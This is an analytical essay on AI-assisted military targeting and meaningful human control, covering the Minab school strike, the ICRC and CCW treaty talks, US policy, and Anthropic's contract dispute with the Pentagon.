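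### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had just begun calling parents to fetch their children. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. The school was beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

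In September, a fact-finding mission of independent experts set up by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the experts concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building itself. They ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the base. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

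The mission found that the Americans were reckless, meaning that they knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead. It did not find that they knew they were attacking a school. The failure to check the target was "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). According to the mission, US forces had intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site but did not verify it properly (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

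Reporting on the Pentagon's inquiry gives a somewhat different account, in which an old database entry was the main problem. Just Security attributes the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that when the preliminary findings leaked, investigators did not yet understand how the old data had reached Central Command, which ran the campaign. Both accounts could be true, but they point to different mistakes, because an old entry can stay on a target list without anyone making the new judgement that a tip about a commander requires.

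There were chances to notice the error. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report, an analyst wrote a note about the school in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the target database. Semafor mentions satellite images showing new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had only the old file would have had little reason to doubt it.

The most serious claim, which Cohen attributes to unnamed sources in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, is that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* states that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development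 software.

As reported, neither inquiry blames AI. Semafor's sources blame humans, and Central Command declined to discuss the question for an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If CNN's sources are right, Minab resembles the *Vincennes* more than the experiments on automation bias, because people overrode a correct warning from a computer. Maven may still have contributed by moving an old entry up the list, or by making the work so fast that nobody stopped to check, but there is no public evidence that it did either.

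The strike also did not result from a failed proportionality judgement. If planners believed the building belonged to a naval base, they would have had no reason to count the people inside as civilians. Their estimate of civilian harm could then have been close to zero, and so below almost any casualty threshold.

But commanders who skip a check to save time do make a value trade-off. Suppose that one in 500 old entries wrongly lists a place like the school as a target, and that checking an entry takes an analyst two hours. Checking 1,000 targets would take 100 analysts about two days and would probably save two such places. Whether the delay is worth it depends on what the enemy could do in those two days and on how much the people in the two buildings count. A commander who ignores the warnings has decided against the delay, perhaps without noticing that the decision put those people's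 lives at risk.

Some of the people who might have raised it had left. From 2022 the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, according to Lawfare, partly to prevent mistaken attacks like this one. Michigan Public reported in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) that the Pentagon had sharply scaled back its civilian-protection office before the strike.

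On 16 September, the day before the UN mission published its findings, witnesses told a congressional hearing in Washington that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports this warning, since senior officers approved it and that did not protect the children. It gives less support to the idea that AI was moving too fast for the officers, because CNN reported that the commanders were themselves in a hurry.

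More automation might even have helped. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a human to examine. Such a check could well have found the school, though if commanders had already ignored one set of warnings, they might have ignored this one too. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a thinly sourced report.

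### A platoon leader's mistake

People also attack the wrong target without any AI. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009, when Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts suggested the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

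Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he argues that "AI computes; it does not judge," so a machine should only inform such decisions, at least in close ground combat.

His story is good evidence that a trained and conscientious officer can be wrong when all his information agrees. The reports may not have been as independent as they seemed, since men who have heard that the enemy is close are more likely to mistake a moving figure for an enemy. A machine with the same inputs might have made the same mistake or detected that the location didn't fit, and we can't judge from one case which is more common.

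It is weaker evidence for the conclusion Ramos draws, because the judgement he wants to protect failed. He then took responsibility, which the machine could not have done. This is the strongest part of his case, but it concerns who should answer for a decision rather than who makes better ones.

The story also has little to do with weighing civilian harm. Ramos misidentified the people he was shooting at, as the planners at Minab apparently misidentified a building. He did not accept a risk to bystanders for military gain.

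### Why the cause is so hard to find

Suppose software wrongly gives a baker a high score as a suspected militant because he often phones a cousin in Hamas. An officer looks at his file for 20 seconds. The army allows up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and the strike on the baker's home kills him and 15 of his neighbours.

Investigators can't tell from the rubble whether the score, the limit or the officer was to blame. More than one may have been, since a better score, a limit of ten or a careful officer would each have saved all 16 people. The army could truthfully say that the officer should have checked, the officer that the software was usually right, and the software company that it never set the limit.

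To find out more, an investigator would need the score and the data behind it, the estimate of civilian deaths, the limit in force that day, and a log of what the officer saw and for how long. Only the army has these records, and it usually classifies them. Outsiders get the names of the dead, fragments of the weapon and whatever sources choose to tell them. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error in a February 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a spokesperson pointed to an internal investigation.

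The evidence on Minab has been hard to get even inside the military. US forces normally assess a notable strike in three stages, and in the last one analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July and that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with the people involved. A US official replied that the independent investigation replaced the last stage, and that the failures went back years and involved several layers. The investigator submitted a report in April. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

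The people who do talk have their own interests. An officer protects the commanders by blaming an old database, and an official who blames the commanders protects a program the Pentagon has paid for. ProPublica recounts that President Trump first said, without evidence, that Iran had bombed the school.

Armies also rarely publish how many strikes went as planned or how many they called off. Without those numbers, outsiders can't work out an error rate or compare it with the error rate of human staffs choosing similar targets.

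If the officers' account is right, the army relaxed its limits in Gaza at about the same time as it began to rely heavily on Lavender, so researchers can't separate the effects of the two changes using the early death toll. The New York Times reported that the army halved the limit for some low-ranking militants from November 2023. If the army released its estimates and results for strikes on these militants before and after that change, researchers could start to measure how many deaths came from the limit and how many from Lavender's list.

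## Meaningful human control in theory and in official rules

Senior officers approved the strike on the school at Minab, and by the Israeli officers' account, people also reviewed the names on Lavender's list. A rule that a human must approve every attack would have changed neither case. In an April 2013 paper on British policy, the British campaign group Article 36 called for a stricter rule, "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. This means that people understand and influence the use of force enough to answer for it.

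Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the word "meaningful" in a 2016 briefing for the group. Most people reject a weapon that nobody controls, but someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon either.

A rule might restrict machines because they cannot weigh lives against military gain, because they do it unreliably, or because nobody should leave the decision to them however well they do it. As software improves, a rule based on unreliability should loosen, but not one based on impermissibility. Article 36 treats weighing by a machine as impermissible without meaningful human control, so its demand for that control would apply even to a machine that gave acceptable answers.

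### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by adapting John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, you have the control needed to be responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is your own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply similar conditions to a whole system of people, machines and institutions.

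The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts where it operates. If a commander wants to spare children and a school bus stops beside the target, the system should hold fire. The system does not need reasons of its own to do this, so the condition does not depend on whether machines can act for reasons.

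The tracing condition requires a link from what the system does to at least one person who helped to design or use it. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. In Fischer and Ravizza's example, a driver who crashes because he is too drunk to react to the road is still responsible, because he was sober when he decided to drink. A commander may likewise be responsible for what a weapon does hours after its launch.

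Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike.

### Ten seconds, a set of points and a staff meeting

The junior operator at the farmhouse saw little more than a score of 20 and had ten seconds to press the button. We can test for tracking by changing the facts. If the weapon had calculated two expected deaths instead of four, the score would have been 60 and she would have pressed the button. She would still have pressed it if wedding guests had been arriving and the sensors had missed them, because the score would still have been 20. Her approval did not make the system respond to anything the formula left out.

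She doesn't satisfy the tracing condition either, because she could not know what the score was based on. Other people might satisfy it, such as the commander who chose the points. The army could then remove the operator's button without losing any control. If she had five minutes, a picture of the house and the estimate of deaths, she might refuse some strikes for good reasons, so her approval would begin to matter.

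The commander who set the point values in advance easily satisfies the tracing condition, since she could have worked out that they would permit four deaths. But the weapon failed the tracking condition, because it applied the point values in a case where her own reasons would have led her to refuse the strike.

A limit of two deaths would have fixed that fault. Zając's example of the abandoned tank is a harder case, because the reason for attacking disappears and the weapon does not detect this.

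An army could measure tracking by having the commander judge 200 imagined strikes and comparing her verdicts with the weapon's. Suppose they agree on 190, and the ten they disagree on are the only cases involving abandoned equipment. The weapon then does not respond to whether equipment has been abandoned, despite the 95% agreement. The overall rate of agreement is therefore a poor measure of tracking, and testers would have to check each relevant fact separately.

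A staff with an adviser system and six hours to deliberate can do better on both conditions. They can notice things nobody wrote into the software, ask how it reached an estimate, or wait until a school has closed. The commander knows she will answer for the decision. But the staff can respond only to the facts that reach them. Even careful deliberation will address the wrong question if they accept the software's labels for the men at the warehouse, as the experiments on automation bias suggest they easily might.

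Minab shows that tracking can also fail when humans make every decision. Presumably none of the commanders wanted to bomb a primary school, but the process did not respond to the fact that the building had become a school. By this definition, they lacked meaningful human control, whether or not AI contributed to the mistake.

It is less clear whose reasons the system should track. One of the Israeli lawyers in Noll's story answered "as many as needed". A weapon that applied this answer would track its user's reasons and still cause excessive harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that only relevant moral reasons count. But then somebody has to decide how much weight those reasons deserve, and experts disagree widely about that. It might be enough to require the weapon to respond to facts everybody considers relevant, such as the number of civilians nearby, and let the commander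 weigh them within the limits of the law.

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a machine can weigh moral trade-offs, and may do so if it responds reliably to human reasons and someone who understands the machine can answer for the result.

### Is the phrase too vague?

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre noted in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) that diplomats and campaigners had taken up the phrase "meaningful human control" before agreeing on what it meant. They suggested that people should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and that the weapon should be properly tested and its operators trained to use it.

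A strict definition of meaningful human control could rule out weapons that armies have used for generations. American bomber crews in the Second World War, for example, had little control over whom their bombs killed. But a definition could also be so loose that it rules out no weapons at all. A general who launched a weapon to operate for a month might then claim to control it because she had chosen that period.

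The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof observed in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the term's vagueness also helps states to agree. The word "excessive" in the proportionality rule is vague too, and states have lived with it since 1977. But the experiments on officers show that people who accept the same word may set very different limits. Supporters of human control could reduce this problem by specifying how long a weapon may operate, over what area and against what targets.

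The philosopher Nathan Wood argued in 2025 that the law of armed conflict constrains how people use weapons, and so does not support a blanket ban on autonomous ones. For example, releasing a weapon that cannot tell a fishing boat from a patrol boat would be unlawful in a busy harbour, but a commander might lawfully use it against a fleet in empty ocean. The duty to judge proportionality falls on the people who plan and order the attack, and they can meet it by keeping the weapon away from places where it would have to judge proportionality itself.

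The law bans some weapons outright, but states usually had to agree on those bans, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995 and as many did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Wood's argument therefore counts against campaigners who think existing law already forbids autonomous weapons, but it does not show that states would be wrong to make a new law. On his view, machine weighing is not impossible or impermissible in general, though it may be too unreliable for a particular use.

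### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It leaves out the word "control". The directive also requires rigorous testing and, unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it is fielded. According to the department's announcement, people who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war.

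A commander can exercise judgement before launching a weapon but have no control over it afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that described "appropriate" as "a flexible term" because no fixed level of human judgement suits every situation. The same paper argued that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, which is close to the tracking condition.

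Horowitz had joined the Pentagon by the time it revised the directive. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted him as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing a chance to clear up the ambiguities in the 2012 version. The criticism seems fair, because an official could call the operator's ten seconds or the commander's points appropriate, or reject both.

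The directive also leaves out systems that are not weapons, so it presumably does not cover a program such as Maven when it only recommends targets, although those recommendations can affect who dies. The directive treats the weighing of moral trade-offs by machines as something that may be unreliable, and relies on testing, approval and care to manage the risk. It does not treat such weighing as impossible or forbid it in principle. In July 2026, Just Security described an update of the directive as pending.

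America's allies use different terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a British policy of "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Wider British doctrine does use "meaningful human control", which it would achieve through "context-appropriate human involvement". None of these phrases implies that machines cannot weigh lives or must never do so. The NATO principle is mainly about who is responsible for the result.

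### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC proposed much more specific rules in 2021. They would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of use, confine the weapons to places without civilians, and require human supervision with time to intervene.

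The learning weapon at the farmhouse would probably fall under the first ban, because nobody could predict how it would score a launcher. The weapon with fixed values would not, because its rule was simple and it attacked equipment. But the ICRC's proposed limits would keep it from operating near a family's home. A weapon that obeyed these limits would hardly ever have to weigh civilian harm. The proposal resembles Zając's simplest way to comply, except that a treaty would replace the commander's choice.

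The ban on unpredictable weapons implies that machines weigh moral trade-offs unreliably, while the ban on attacking people implies that they should not weigh them at all, since the ICRC gives ethical as well as legal reasons for it. The ICRC also has a practical reason for separating people from equipment. The law protects a soldier as soon as he surrenders or collapses from a wound, so a weapon that targets soldiers has to recognise a change that may consist of a gesture. Critics may still find the distinction artificial, because a missile that destroys a launcher usually kills its crew, who can also surrender.

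### The UN experts' text

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. They gave the work to a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's task was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025).

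The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (December 2025 draft) uses both terms, calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It prohibits attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons and requires users to follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. States may not make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, except for the few they need for training and developing countermeasures.

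That last ban would prohibit very little if it covered only weapons that nobody could ever use lawfully, because even a crude weapon might be lawful to use in an empty desert. The requirement of human judgement and control could restrict more, but its effect depends on what is considered appropriate in each context.

Delegates argued about the draft's wording in early 2026. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records complaints that the draft no longer included earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow for human control. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed a passage recognising that people cannot transfer responsibility and accountability to machines.

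This draft treats handing responsibility to a machine as impermissible and some weapons as too unreliable to use lawfully. It does not treat weighing moral trade-offs as impossible for a machine, and it leaves room for a machine to do so if people exercise enough judgement and control and answer for the outcome.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. States agreed more on the wording than on its meaning. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. A state could therefore endorse the report and continue to use its weapons as before.

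### Geneva, November 2026

The parties to the CCW had to decide in November what to do with the experts' work. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly had already urged them to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article on the preparations, describes two timetables. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft by 2028.

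Jurist names the seven as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. A count by Stop Killer Robots found 98 states that supported negotiating binding rules or were open to it. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, draws on reports by Politico and NPR for many of the other positions:

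| State or organisation | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| The seven countries | A legally binding protocol |
| ICRC | Binding rules within a year |
| France | A document with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol |
| United States | Five more years of talks, on optional guidelines |
| Russia | No mandate to negotiate, because existing law already governs these weapons |
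| Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | No binding rules, according to two EU diplomats |

Most of these positions concern the legal form of the rules and do not settle whether machines can weigh lives. Russia's position implies that machines may weigh lives wherever existing law allows it. The American position is compatible with the directive, which treats the problem as one of reliability. The ICRC brought its 2021 objections of principle to Geneva.

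The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November and ran into the next morning. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the text became weaker through the night. A "framework protocol" became a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about two o'clock, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three they were gone.

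The states finally told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. This was some progress, because the old mandate covered only elements of an instrument. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate leaves open whether machine weighing is impossible, unreliable or impermissible.

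Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as many states did for anti-personnel mines when the CCW could not agree on a ban. States could adopt a new treaty without American or Russian consent, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While diplomats argued about a treaty, the American company Anthropic tried to limit by contract how its AI model Claude could be used. Claude had been available to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but continued to prohibit lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

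Anthropic's reason for the first prohibition was mainly technical. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. Anthropic also described its limits as essential to its values, but its case against autonomous killing treated AI's weighing of moral trade-offs as unreliable for now, not as impossible or permanently impermissible.

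The restriction did not obviously cover Claude's work in the Iran war. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that humans made the final decisions. A ban on autonomous warfare would still let military staff use Claude as an adviser, and they can defer too much to its advice.

The department's objection was mostly about who decides. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, later wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". In its demand, the department treated machine weighing as none of the three. It wanted to be free to choose any lawful use.

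Amodei refused the demand on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the memorandum behind that decision. In it, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited the refusal, Anthropic's ability to change the model, and a report that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. He doubted that the software would keep working when the military needed it. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

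Each side has a point about reliability. A developer usually knows more than its customers about when a model fails. But the government, unlike the company, answers to voters for how it fights, and a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will do what she asks. The California court found that Anthropic's limit existed only as a written term, because the company could neither enforce it technically nor see directly how the department used Claude.

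If the department let a model choose targets after its developer had called it unfit for this, the officials who approved it could not later claim that nobody had understood the risk. The warning would make it easier to trace responsibility to them, as the tracing condition requires, but it would not make the people in danger any safer.

Two courts reached different results under different laws, and neither had to decide whether a machine may weigh lives. On 27 August the California court set aside one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another designation, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the legal definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because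 she thought the law covered sabotage and deception, not open restrictions on how a customer may use a product.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation upheld in September remains in place until a court or the department changes it.

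It also matters which limits are law, because the contract term that Anthropic refused covers "all lawful uses". The directive on autonomous weapons is the department's own policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement. If Congress passed it, using Claude without such judgement would no longer be lawful, so the contract term would not cover it. Like the directive, the draft would allow machines to weigh trade-offs under human judgement, and officials would still have to decide how much judgement is appropriate.
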